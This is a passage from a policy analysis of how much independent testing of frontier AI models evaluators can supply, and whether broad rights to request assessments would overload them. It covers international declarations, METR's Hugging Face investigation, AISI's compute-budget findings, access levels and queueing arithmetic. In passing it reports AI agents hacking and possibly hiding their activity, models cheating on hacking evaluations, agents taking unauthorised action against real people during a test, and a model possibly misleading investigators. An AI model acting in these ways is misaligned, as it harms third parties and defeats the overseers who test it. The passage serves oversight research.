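The Paris Call of 9 November is more useful because developers signed it too. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), included six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are on both lists. According to BetaKit's *Government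 of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, Google and Meta had not signed, and nobody had explained how the commitments would be enforced.

The developers promised to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. A company could therefore answer almost any request by saying that its present arrangements are enough. In another clause, all the signatories committed to ensuring compliance with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation.

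The word "recognized" may matter to a small country. Instead of writing its own standards for frontier models, Sierra Leone could formally recognise somebody else's, then ask OpenAI to show through an independent evaluator that its model meets them. OpenAI could still refuse, but that would be harder to reconcile with what it signed. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. If they do, countries that rely on other people's evaluations will have more results to use.

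At the Barbados summit on 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres urged states to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks "backed by independent and credible oversight", as quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. States might begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Guterres can't oblige any state or company to do this, so for now his appeal doesn't give governments an assessment they can request.

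### Proposals for an international body

The leaders behind the September statement asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency's inspectors can visit nuclear sites because governments have signed agreements to let them in. An AI agency with inspectors would need similar agreements from the United States and China, where most frontier developers are. "Enable verification" could also mean something weaker, such as approving national institutes to do the verification.

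About 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed a narrower body on 13 October. It would oversee standards for containing models capable of hacking and keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). It would not assess models at a state's request.

An older idea comes closer. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed a consortium of developers and outside evaluators that would coordinate evaluations and develop standards from them. They argued that evaluators, developers and regulators will coordinate badly if they all have to deal with one another separately. For example, ten governments, five developers and five evaluators would need 125 separate relationships if each dealt directly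 with every member of the other two groups, but only 20 if each dealt with a consortium instead.

They also observed that the evaluators working with frontier developers seemed to study only extreme risks and neglect other large-scale ones. A consortium that took requests from governments might correct some of this. Sierra Leone could send its question about the clinics, and the consortium could check whether a member had already answered it and, if not, find an evaluator. The developer, as a member, might have agreed to standard terms of access in advance. The weakness is that developers would belong to the organisation that decides which assessments to do, so they would need to be barred from voting on individual requests.

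Britain may offer another route. It chairs the G20 group of large economies next year, and Burnham wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. None of these plans goes as far as the chemical weapons treaty, which allows one member to demand an inspection of another.

### Objections and replies

American officials reasonably worry that sharing a model that can find holes in government systems is dangerous until those holes are closed, and that a leak becomes more likely as more governments get access. These risks justify only a delay and careful handling, and in October the Trump administration accepted early British access after all. An international body could send the model to an institute that the developer's government already trusts, and give only the findings to the country that requested the assessment. Canada's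 AI safety institute has similarly argued that published results should be open about a test's aims and methods but omit dangerous data and details of jailbreaks.

The country that asked would then have to trust the institute. Kenya might accept British findings about an American model more readily than China would. Trump may also object to the idea, since he wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

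Developers worry about trade secrets, and giving access to a foreign government is more awkward than giving it to a non-profit like METR, particularly if that government has its own AI company to promote. A body could reduce the risk by using evaluators with no stake in a rival and by withholding the most sensitive material from them, as Anthropic does with METR.

The objection that most countries have no power over American or Chinese companies is harder to answer. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, told reporters that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He thinks the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing laws and threatening executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. This would probably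 be faster, but it would help other countries only indirectly, because neither the EU nor the United States has to share what it learns with countries such as Sierra Leone.

Governments have some power as customers. Sierra Leone can't make a Californian company open its servers, but it can refuse to buy a chatbot that no independent evaluator has checked. A developer can easily do without one small buyer, so several health ministries would do better to set the same condition together. They could test open-weight models, which include many of the best Chinese ones, without the developer's permission. Neither approach works for models that a developer uses only internally, because those models are neither sold nor released.

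## How much work is one assessment, and how many can evaluators do?

A small team of specialists must carry out each assessment, whoever requests it. AISI's routine pre-release tests take a week or two. METR's study of AI agents inside four developers took longer. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning, and published its findings on 19 May, two months after the period the study covered. An investigation after an incident can take less time on site but still use a lot of computing power, as METR found when it looked into the hacking of Hugging Face.

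### What the Hugging Face investigation took

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. On 29 July the three agreed seven questions with OpenAI, such as which models took part and whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. They made three two-day visits to OpenAI's offices, starting that evening, on 5 August and on 15 August, and published on 26 August. The visits took 18 person-days, not counting the writing or the time of nine OpenAI researchers they questioned in some depth.

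METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also reports the investigation's costs. METR took no fee and paid its staff from its own funds. OpenAI supplied free credits for its models, and the team used about $400,000 worth, or roughly $22,000 for each person-day on site. The company under investigation therefore provided most of the budget in kind.

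The team needed the credits because it had to use AI to read the evidence, which consisted of about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. The team's own agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, produced over a thousand pages of analysis, which the researchers then had to check. One of these agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the researchers. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher would have avoided most of the errors but would have needed far more than six days.

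The extra visits helped a lot. At first the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They didn't get a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board, until the third visit. Before then they had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept coming up, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was actually a name for an agent, usually one that had been handing out work to hundreds of others. A report written after two days would probably have included this mistake.

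Even so, the team could not question the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and barred even its own researchers from using it. The team also had to request data from OpenAI instead of retrieving it directly from the company's systems. The assessment did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. With 18 person-days on site and $400,000 of computing, the team reached preliminary answers to seven questions about, in effect, one week of the incident.

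### Why cheap tests can mislead

AISI's results from 2026 are a strong argument against running smaller tests of dangerous capabilities on more models when an evaluator is short of money.

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens an AI agent can use on a task to keep tests affordable. In March, AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, each gave some of their private hacking tasks to models released before and during November 2025, with much higher limits than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both let the agents summarise their earlier work so they could continue when their working memory filled up. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget.

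AISI then tested ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on 71 tasks that required the agent to break into a system and find a hidden string of characters. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), each model had five attempts at each task, again with up to 50 million tokens, and the agent was told whether an answer was right when it submitted it.

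AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. It also estimates that the leading models' time horizon, at an 80% success rate instead of METR's 50%, was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The error from using a small budget is also growing, because newer models gain more from a larger one. Over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Tests with small budgets therefore tend to underestimate the newest models most, and these are usually the ones people are worried about.

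Repeating a test with a small token budget many times doesn't solve the problem. AISI's simulated 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with less than 30 million tokens. Twelve attempts at 2.5 million tokens each would use as much computing as one at 30 million, but would presumably all fail. McFadyen and colleagues similarly found, on other benchmarks, that splitting a budget among several short attempts helped least on tasks where the agent works in an environment that keeps a record of what it has done, such as writing software or hacking.

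The larger tests are still affordable. In the March study, AISI paid about $10 for an average attempt and less than $60 for the most expensive. At the average price, running 71 tasks five times each would cost about $3,600 per model. But the success rate rose by about the same amount each time AISI doubled the token budget, so going from 25 to 50 million tokens raises it about as much as going from 2.5 to 5 million, at ten times the cost.

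Longer tasks will also cost much more. AISI estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. If a 50-million-token attempt costs up to $60, a billion-token attempt would cost up to $1,200, and five attempts at each of 71 such tasks would cost up to about $400,000. One kind of test on one model would then use as much money as the whole Hugging Face investigation.

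People also have to review the results. AISI found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, and its staff manually review transcripts for every capability evaluation it publishes to check that cheating hasn't inflated the scores. Longer attempts give them more to review. AISI has released a tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough, which should save some computing.

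The March study covered only hacking, and AISI said it had too few attempts to estimate true success rates precisely. In the later work, raising the budget to several times its original size produced gains of about 25% on software tasks and slightly less in maths and academic subjects. But on HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

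A cheap test would probably do for the hospital whose discharge letters leave out allergies, because its model reads some notes and writes a letter, which is closer to HealthBench than to a 20-hour break-in. Cheap tests are also good for comparing models. AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token limit for its time horizons, because without a limit the models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. But a low score on a cheap test of hacking may only mean that the agent ran out of tokens, so an authority that replaced one expensive test with twenty cheap ones could get twenty reassuring results without knowing whether any of them was true.

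### What deeper access buys

Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models promise evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't specify what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three levels of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
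|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box. Evaluators send prompts and read the output, sometimes including the model's reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box. They also see some of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next token | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box. They see everything inside the model and can train it further | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

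Deeper access gives a more reliable answer for the same effort. An evaluator who sees only the output has to ask a question many times to learn how often the model gives a dangerous reply. An evaluator who also sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs may need fewer repeats. Someone who can see inside the model can attack its safeguards more effectively, and someone who can train it further can check whether it has an ability it seemed to lack. Seeing the developer's own results also helps, because the evaluator can look for what the developer missed and is less likely to raise a false alarm.

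Even METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol was only black-box by this definition, but the European Commission's power to demand a model's weights would extend to AL3.

Each step up in access also gives an evaluator more information that it could leak. The probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. Details of the safety filters would help an attacker get past them. An evaluator who works with several developers might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

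Attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed two notable attempts by outsiders to get into its systems, and in March attackers stole a key that it used to run public models. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive in either incident. Some of its staff now work inside Anthropic, which would give attackers more to look for, though their use of Anthropic's hardware should reduce the risk.

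Charnock and colleagues think the security risks are probably manageable. A developer can let evaluators run their tools on a model without handing over the weights, give them accounts that expire, and keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised reading room. But the company's staff have to set this up, and those who know how may not have time. A longer evaluation also ties up the employees who oversee it and can interfere with a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the company appoint one person to deal with the evaluators, and that both sides use standard terms to shorten negotiations.

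A shortage of evaluators is therefore only part of the problem. If five teams wanted deep access to the same new model in the same week, they would all need help from the same few engineers. The most thorough audits also can't be done yet, whatever the budget. Brundage and colleagues set the second of their four levels of assurance as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and say that the top two are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

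### What slows evaluators down

The most common complaint is too little time before release. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, although some evaluations now last more than 20 working days. A team with a week has to run the tests it already has, because it doesn't have time to design new ones for odd behavior or recheck a surprising result.

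Developers also limit how fast customers can use a model, so an evaluator with an ordinary account may not be able to run enough attempts for a statistically sound result. At OpenAI, the Hugging Face investigators started with a limit of 40 million tokens a minute. OpenAI raised this to 180 million on their second visit and 400 million on their third, which METR said was very helpful. Safety filters also interfered with the investigators' use of GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI gave them a version without the hacking filters.

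A model may change while evaluators are assessing it. Anthropic gave AISI two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and AISI's first published evaluation covered the earlier one. The later version became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. Anyone who relied on the first evaluation would have underestimated the model.

Since the summer of 2026, evaluators have also had to worry more about containing the agents they test. During a routine hacking test at AISI, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. On 1 October AISI described the security changes it had made since and the work that remained.

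Evaluators also run out of tests that are hard enough. AISI says some of the latest models are at the limit of what its suite of short hacking tasks can measure, and METR had a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. Writing harder tasks takes skilled people a long time, and the cost of a single assessment doesn't include that time.

### Staff, money and output

AISI is by far the best resourced of the public bodies. It says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to British public computing. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gave a slightly different count, putting the whole staff at roughly 100 in May. In December 2025, about two years after the institute was created, its director Adam Beaumont wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had tested more than 30 models. That is about 15 a year, though a "test" might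 be a week of automated tasks or several weeks of expert attacks. Dividing the budget by the number of models wouldn't give the price of a test, because the institute also does research and awards grants.

In May 2026 the American centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. ExecutiveGov reported at the time that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models. This figure can't be compared directly with AISI's 30, because AISI counted models and the centre counted evaluations, and one model can have several evaluations.

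By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent head. Staff had left, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many models it has tested since the summer. AP reports that its budget is $10 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts it at $15 million and calls that too little for the job. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks the centre needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

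The EU AI Office, with its 40 or so safety staff, has apparently yet to add a formal evaluation to the total.

For METR and Apollo Research, the most useful figure is how many of their staff one company can occupy. Apollo's team at OpenAI amounts to 24 person-months of work, more than 20 times the on-site effort of the Hugging Face investigation, and METR has the same number of people inside Anthropic. METR has published at least seven substantial assessments in 2026: the study of four companies, the test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the Hugging Face investigation, the study of Anthropic's pace of research, and three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Six of the seven concerned only OpenAI or Anthropic.

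Commercial firms such as Irregular add capacity that nobody outside can measure, because their contracts are usually confidential.

### How many models there were to test

McFadyen and colleagues list 12 models that OpenAI and Anthropic released between April 2025 and April 2026, or nearly one a month. The list is incomplete, and four of its models date from 2026. Later that year, evaluators reported on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5, and on three Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3. Claude Mythos 5.1, which AISI did not get in September, brings the 2026 total to at least 12, not counting any models from Google, Meta or xAI. The full total for the year seems likely to be 20 or more.

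At its average of 15 models a year, AISI could give most, but not all, of these models a short test. The American centre could cover some of the rest, but adding the two bodies' totals would count some models twice, since they sometimes assess the same one, as they did together with Kimi K3. Deep assessments are much scarcer. At METR's pace of about seven a year, most of the year's models would not get one.

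Counting releases also understates the work. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it, so one assessment per model is a minimum. A count of releases also misses some of the most capable models, which are never sold. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was not intended for sale.

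Releases aren't evenly spaced either. Of the 12 models on McFadyen and colleagues' list, two came out in November 2025, two in December and two in February. An evaluator that can assess 15 models a year may still have to turn a developer away if two offer it the same week for testing.

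## Would broad request rights overload evaluators?

If hospitals, firms, researchers and governments could all ask for assessments, evaluators who already can't examine every new model in depth might face far more work. The argument that a broad right would overload them has four premises:

1. Many people may ask.
2. Asking is cheap and answering is expensive.
3. Evaluators' capacity is fixed in the short run.
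4. Nobody screens the requests, so every request leads to an assessment.

If all four are true, requests can easily arrive faster than evaluators can handle them. The backlog then grows, and an urgent question about a model's hacking skills may wait behind dozens of minor complaints.

### Who makes the argument

Most people who write about the shortage of evaluators address a slightly different question from whether broad request rights would overload them. The closest debate is about compulsory reviews. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, would eventually require the most capable models to undergo an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation before release. If the centre missed its deadline because it lacked staff, hardware or "bandwidth", the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026), in a commentary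 with the same title, objects that developers would escape the review exactly when the centre was overloaded, and suggests giving the centre a limited extension instead.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has a similar gap. A developer that can't appoint a qualified outside evaluator doesn't have to use one, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. These rules aren't about requests from the public, but they make the overload argument more serious. If minor requests kept every qualified evaluator busy, a developer might be able to release a dangerous model with no outside test.

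Others worry that there are too few evaluators. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, told Illinois legislators that there were no certified auditors or accepted standards for frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum says there is still a shortage of people who are good at drawing out a model's abilities and also know a field like biology well. Charnock and colleagues worry more about the demands on developers' engineers, who have to set up secure access.

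Evaluators say they are struggling with short deadlines, expensive tests and limits on how much they can use a model, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, thinks these problems are "downstream" of companies giving access voluntarily. The complaints did not include too many requests, but this is weak evidence about whether a broad right would overload evaluators, since hardly anyone except the developer can now start a deep assessment.

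### How long the queue would get

The simplest mathematical model of a queue has one team that handles requests one at a time, in the order they arrive. Requests arrive at random, and some assessments take much longer than others. In the long run, the mean time from a request to the finished report is

1 / (capacity − arrivals),

where capacity is the number of assessments the team can finish in a year and arrivals is the number of requests it receives in a year. The answer is in years.

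The illustrative team in the table can finish 12 assessments a year. This is reasonable for one team assessing one model at a time because, according to Charnock and colleagues, the EU code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations.

| Requests a year | Mean time from request to report | Average number of requests waiting or under way |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 months | 1 |
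| 9 | 4 months | 3 |
| 10 | 6 months | 5 |
| 11 | 1 year | 11 |
| 12 or more | No stable average, because the backlog grows without limit | No limit |

At six requests a year, the team is idle half the time, and the average request waits a month and then takes a month to assess. Going from ten requests a year to eleven adds only 10% more work but doubles the average time from request to completed assessment, from six months to a year. A team that is nearly always busy has little slack, so it takes a long time to catch up if three requests arrive together or one assessment runs long.

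The model is too pessimistic in some ways. If every assessment took exactly a month, the mean time to complete a request at 11 requests a year would be about six and a half months instead of a year. Some people would also give up waiting or decide not to ask. But requests would probably come in bunches, since developers often release models close together, which would lengthen delays. Under any of these assumptions, a team that can do only 12 assessments a year but has to do more will fall further and further behind.

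Even the shorter delays are long compared with the time a frontier model stays in the lead. Claude Opus 4.6 took the lead on METR's measure of task length in February 2026, with an estimate of 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that this was twice the estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. At that pace, the team with six requests a year would deliver its average report around the time a better model appeared. With ten requests, the lead could have changed three times before the average report arrived. Tests also go out of date. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index warned that models take only months to master evaluations that their designers had expected to stay hard for years.

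Some assessment findings stay useful longer than others. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-changing things, such as a company's governance and safety culture, at regular intervals, and reviewing new releases and serious incidents as they happen. A finding that the safety team has no power to stop a launch may still be true six months later, but customers probably learn little about the model they now use from a six-month-old jailbreak test. Deep assessments are also slow, even when evaluators have no backlog. METR's study of Anthropic's pace of research, for example, took months.

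### Considering a request is much cheaper than carrying it out

The table assumes that every request becomes an assessment. A right to request one doesn't require this, because the body that receives the request can consider it and refuse.

Suppose considering a request takes two staff-days, enough to read the evidence, try a few examples and write a short reply. Considering a hundred requests would then take 200 staff-days, the same as one assessment that occupies ten people for 20 working days. Carrying out all hundred assessments would keep that team busy for more than eight years.

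Considering requests takes staff time, though. If the evaluators did it themselves, the team's capacity would fall from 12 assessments a year to 11. If the team was carrying out ten a year, the average assessment would then take a year to finish instead of six months. To keep the average at six months, the team would have to accept only nine a year. Considering a thousand requests would take up 2,000 of the team's 2,400 staff-days and leave time for only two assessments.

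The comparison also depends on the size of the assessment. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident took 18 person-days on site, so considering nine requests would have taken as long as that work. The investigation also used about $400,000 of computing, so a hundred of that size would cost about $40 million in computing alone, even if there were enough people to do them.

People other than the evaluators could read the requests first. It takes a rare specialist to find out whether a model could run a cyberattack, but a nurse and a software engineer could tell from the hospital's discharge letters whether the missing allergies came from the model or from the hospital's own program. At two days per request, one full-time employee could consider about a hundred a year, and the specialists would spend time only on the requests that reached them.

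A right to be considered can be useful even if evaluators refuse nearly every request. If the team accepted ten of the hundred requests, the other ninety people would still have an unexamined model, but a refusal with reasons can help the person who asked, and the refusals together would be a record of what evaluators can't get to. Brundage and colleagues want companies, donors and insurers to pay for public reports, at least every quarter, that include how much auditing capacity exists and how fast it is growing. A count of the worthwhile requests that evaluators had to refuse would help readers judge whether that capacity was enough.

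### How many different questions would people ask?

Millions of people use frontier models, but few companies make them. Khan counts roughly five frontier labs in the United States and thinks this is few enough for the government to assess them itself instead of creating an industry of private assessors. According to *AI Act Documents*, the drafters of the safety chapter of the EU's code assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have systemic-risk duties. Khan warns, however, that the volume of assessments could grow as companies make more versions of their models and use more of them internally.

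Many requests would therefore be about the same few models, and some would be about the same fault. If forty hospitals noticed that one model was leaving out allergies, an evaluator could answer them all with one test. If a hundred requests a year covered only eight different questions, the team in the table would answer them in three months on average, or four if it also had to sort the requests. METR did something similar when it studied AI agents at four developers in a single exercise, although nobody outside had asked it to.

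One assessment can serve many people only if they are allowed to see it, which is an argument for giving requesters a right to results. They also need to know whether the results apply to them. Two hospitals may use the same model with different instructions, or one may still be on an older version. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to come with its assumptions and the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when an important assumption is no longer true. A hospital could then check its own setup against the report before requesting another assessment.

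Model updates limit how much work evaluators can save by answering many requests with one assessment. If the developer changes the model every month, one assessment can answer forty requests about the March version, but a request about the April version may require testing again. Evaluators could probably reuse the same test, which would take much less work than designing a new one.

The cost of answering a request also varies widely. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one academic project recently spent about $40,000 running AI agents through nine benchmarks on nine models. It also cites an experiment in which the most expensive agent setup cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks. The evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios about a request to build a harder hacking benchmark out of unpublished software flaws. To do it responsibly,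 the company thought it would have to buy information about the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. A check on discharge letters would need nothing like this. A broad right would probably attract many small requests, though people who fear a flood tend to picture every request as a large one.

### Would demand create more evaluators?

Illinois may soon provide evidence on whether evaluators would be overloaded. SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. NetChoice called the requirement impossible to comply with and noted that companies would risk penalties of up to $3 million. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, called the objection weak because companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and the requirement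 would itself draw people into the field. The audit is also fairly modest, since it only checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill.

The second view seems more plausible for Illinois, at least for an audit of that kind. Accountants and security consultants already check whether companies follow their own rules, and some of them could learn to do it for AI developers. But the Illinois law makes the developer pay. Giving others, such as hospitals, a right to request assessments would create demand without giving evaluators money to hire staff, unless the law also said who must pay.

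More funding would help evaluators cope. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. OpenAI's blueprint would let the American centre give grants to new assessment organisations. In the illustrative queue, a team that receives 11 requests a year and raises its capacity from 12 assessments a year to 13 cuts the mean time from request to completion from a year to six months.

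The harder problem is finding people. Khan thinks that even if Congress gave the American centre about $100 million a year, its main constraint would be a shortage of experts, who can earn more in industry. Brundage and colleagues suggest training doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and professors, many of whom already have the technical skills and could use the extra income. They also warn that an auditor's legal liability may be far out of proportion to its fee, so auditors might reasonably refuse to assess the most dangerous systems. More demand could therefore attract many auditors to the easy cases while leaving few for the hard ones.

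Overload could also lower standards. Brundage and colleagues favour using demand to make the field grow, but warn that asking for the impossible encourages auditors to cut corners. A legal deadline for every request might produce reports that are on time but superficial. That may be worse than a queue, because people may believe the work has been done when it hasn't.

### Rivals and other strategic requests

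A competitor might file requests to slow down another company, and in the queue model it would need only a few. Suppose the team normally gets nine requests a year and completes each in four months on average. If a rival adds two more a year, the mean time rises to a year for everyone. But if the team only has to consider the rival's requests, not carry out the assessments, they take four staff-days in total.

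The rival would also need a rule that made the other company wait for the assessment. Under the European rules and the American bills, a request doesn't by itself hold up a release. OpenAI's blueprint would create such a wait, but only until the deadline. A developer that wanted to avoid a review of its own model would then have a reason to misuse the system, since it would benefit if the centre was too busy to finish in time. A right that let anyone add to the centre's compulsory work would make this easier, so voluntary and compulsory work should not share one queue.

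A competitor might also use requests to learn secrets, such as whether another company's new filter reads the model's private reasoning or only its final answer. A detailed report would give the competitor this information. The evaluator can prevent most of this by answering only the safety question of whether dangerous material gets past the filter. Some risk of leaks would remain, as it does whenever an evaluator works with several companies.

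People other than competitors can also make strategic requests. A campaign might send thousands of copies of one letter, or a developer might request an assessment of something it knows its model does well so that it can advertise the result. The copies would be easy to merge, but the developer's request would be harder to deal with because it might look reasonable. Only someone comparing it with the other requests would see that it was a poor use of evaluators' time.

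### What a narrow right would miss

The easiest way to avoid a queue is to let very few people request assessments, or to limit requests to extreme risks. OpenAI's blueprint takes the second approach, concentrating on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and AI that improves itself. Khan finds this focus defensible because these risks are the catastrophic ones, and considers it easier to administer in principle. But there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or self-improvement. The blueprint also leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and harm to consumers.

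Outsiders have often found problems like these. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) describes how researchers and civil society groups uncovered the spread of disinformation on social media, an increase in hate speech on Twitter and a bias in how YouTube recommended right-wing content. *AI auditing* (2024) reports that campaign groups often represent the people an AI system has harmed, and that their audits have led to lawsuits and moratoriums. If only national security officials could request an assessment, they would have no reason to ask about the hospital's letters, and the evaluators' short queue would not show how many patients the letters had harmed.

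This evidence also weakens the case for a right to specialist assessments. The groups found those harms mainly without help from evaluators like METR. The American Civil Liberties Union, for example, collects data from websites and files requests for public records. Assessing many harms to ordinary users may require clinicians, statisticians or lawyers with access to the public product, so those requests would not join the queue for evaluators who can test a model for scheming. If so, a broad right to request assessments would create a separate queue for each kind of expertise, some much shorter than others.

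### Which rights the argument defeats

Overload is a decisive objection to giving everyone the right to an assessment on demand. Requests would not be screened and would probably bring no funding. Once valid requests neared the evaluators' capacity, reports would arrive too late to be useful for fast-changing models, and important work would be delayed along with everything else. Merging duplicate requests would postpone this, but a popular model with many faults could still raise more distinct questions than a few teams could answer.

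A right to request an assessment and have the request considered would be easily manageable at a few hundred requests a year. A right to a reasoned reply would take more work, because someone has to write the reasons and may have to defend them. It would need its own staff and, at thousands of requests a year, less labor-intensive ways to sort them. Letting people see results would add little work for evaluators beyond removing confidential details, and should reduce the number of requests. A right of access to models would mainly burden the developers' engineers, so the length of the evaluators' queue doesn't show whether it is feasible.

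A right to an assessment can also be workable if few enough parties hold it. Suppose 20 public bodies could each demand one assessment every four years. The illustrative team would receive five requests a year, and the average report would take less than two months. If each body could demand one every year, the team would never catch up.

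## What happened where other fields gave many people a right to ask?

Queue calculations can show what happens at a given number of requests, but not how many requests people would make. Other fields offer evidence on this, because governments have for decades let outsiders ask a public body to open its records or investigate a car. The results range from an enormous backlog to a right that apparently nobody has ever used.

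### Two American schemes open to anyone

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets almost anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The agency must search for them and release whatever the law doesn't exempt, normally within 20 working days. It can't use a staff shortage as a reason to refuse. This is close to a right to have the work done, which is much more than a right to have the request considered.

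According to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026), federal agencies received 1,707,197 requests in the 2025 fiscal year and processed 1,635,055. The number received was 14% higher than the year before and more than twice as high as in 2015. At the end of the year, 339,671 requests were past the legal deadline, an increase of 27%. A simple request took 49 days on average, up from 23 in 2015.

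The agencies processed about 4% fewer requests than they received that year, which was enough to increase the backlog by more than a quarter. OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) found that the number of full-time FOIA staff at 25 large agencies fell by 16% in a year. Across the whole government, fewer people processed 9% more requests than the year before.

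The same legal right strained some agencies far more than others. The Department of Homeland Security, which many people ask for their own immigration files, received 60% of all requests and had half of the backlog. Of the 117 agencies, 72 had fewer than 100 overdue requests each.

About 47% of processed requests led to the release of at least some records. For another 30%, the agency had no matching records, and it closed 8% as improper and 3% as duplicates. The system cost $661 million, or roughly $400 per processed request, and each full-time employee handled about 340 requests a year. Fees covered 0.4% of the cost, so requesters paid almost nothing on average.

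People who dislike an agency's answer can appeal, and these appeals now have their own backlog. Agencies received about 32,000 appeals in 2025, only about one for every 50 requests processed, but 59% more than in 2024. The number of overdue appeals more than doubled to 11,652. Any system that gives people a reasoned reply they can dispute could develop a similar backlog.

Anyone can also petition the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, to investigate a suspected vehicle defect, but the agency has much more freedom to refuse. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of agency action on the petition* (1995), it must grant or deny the petition within 120 days. In deciding, it may consider its resources, its priorities and its chances of winning any resulting court case. It must publish its reasons if it denies the petition. If it grants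 the petition, it opens an investigation, which may or may not end in a recall.

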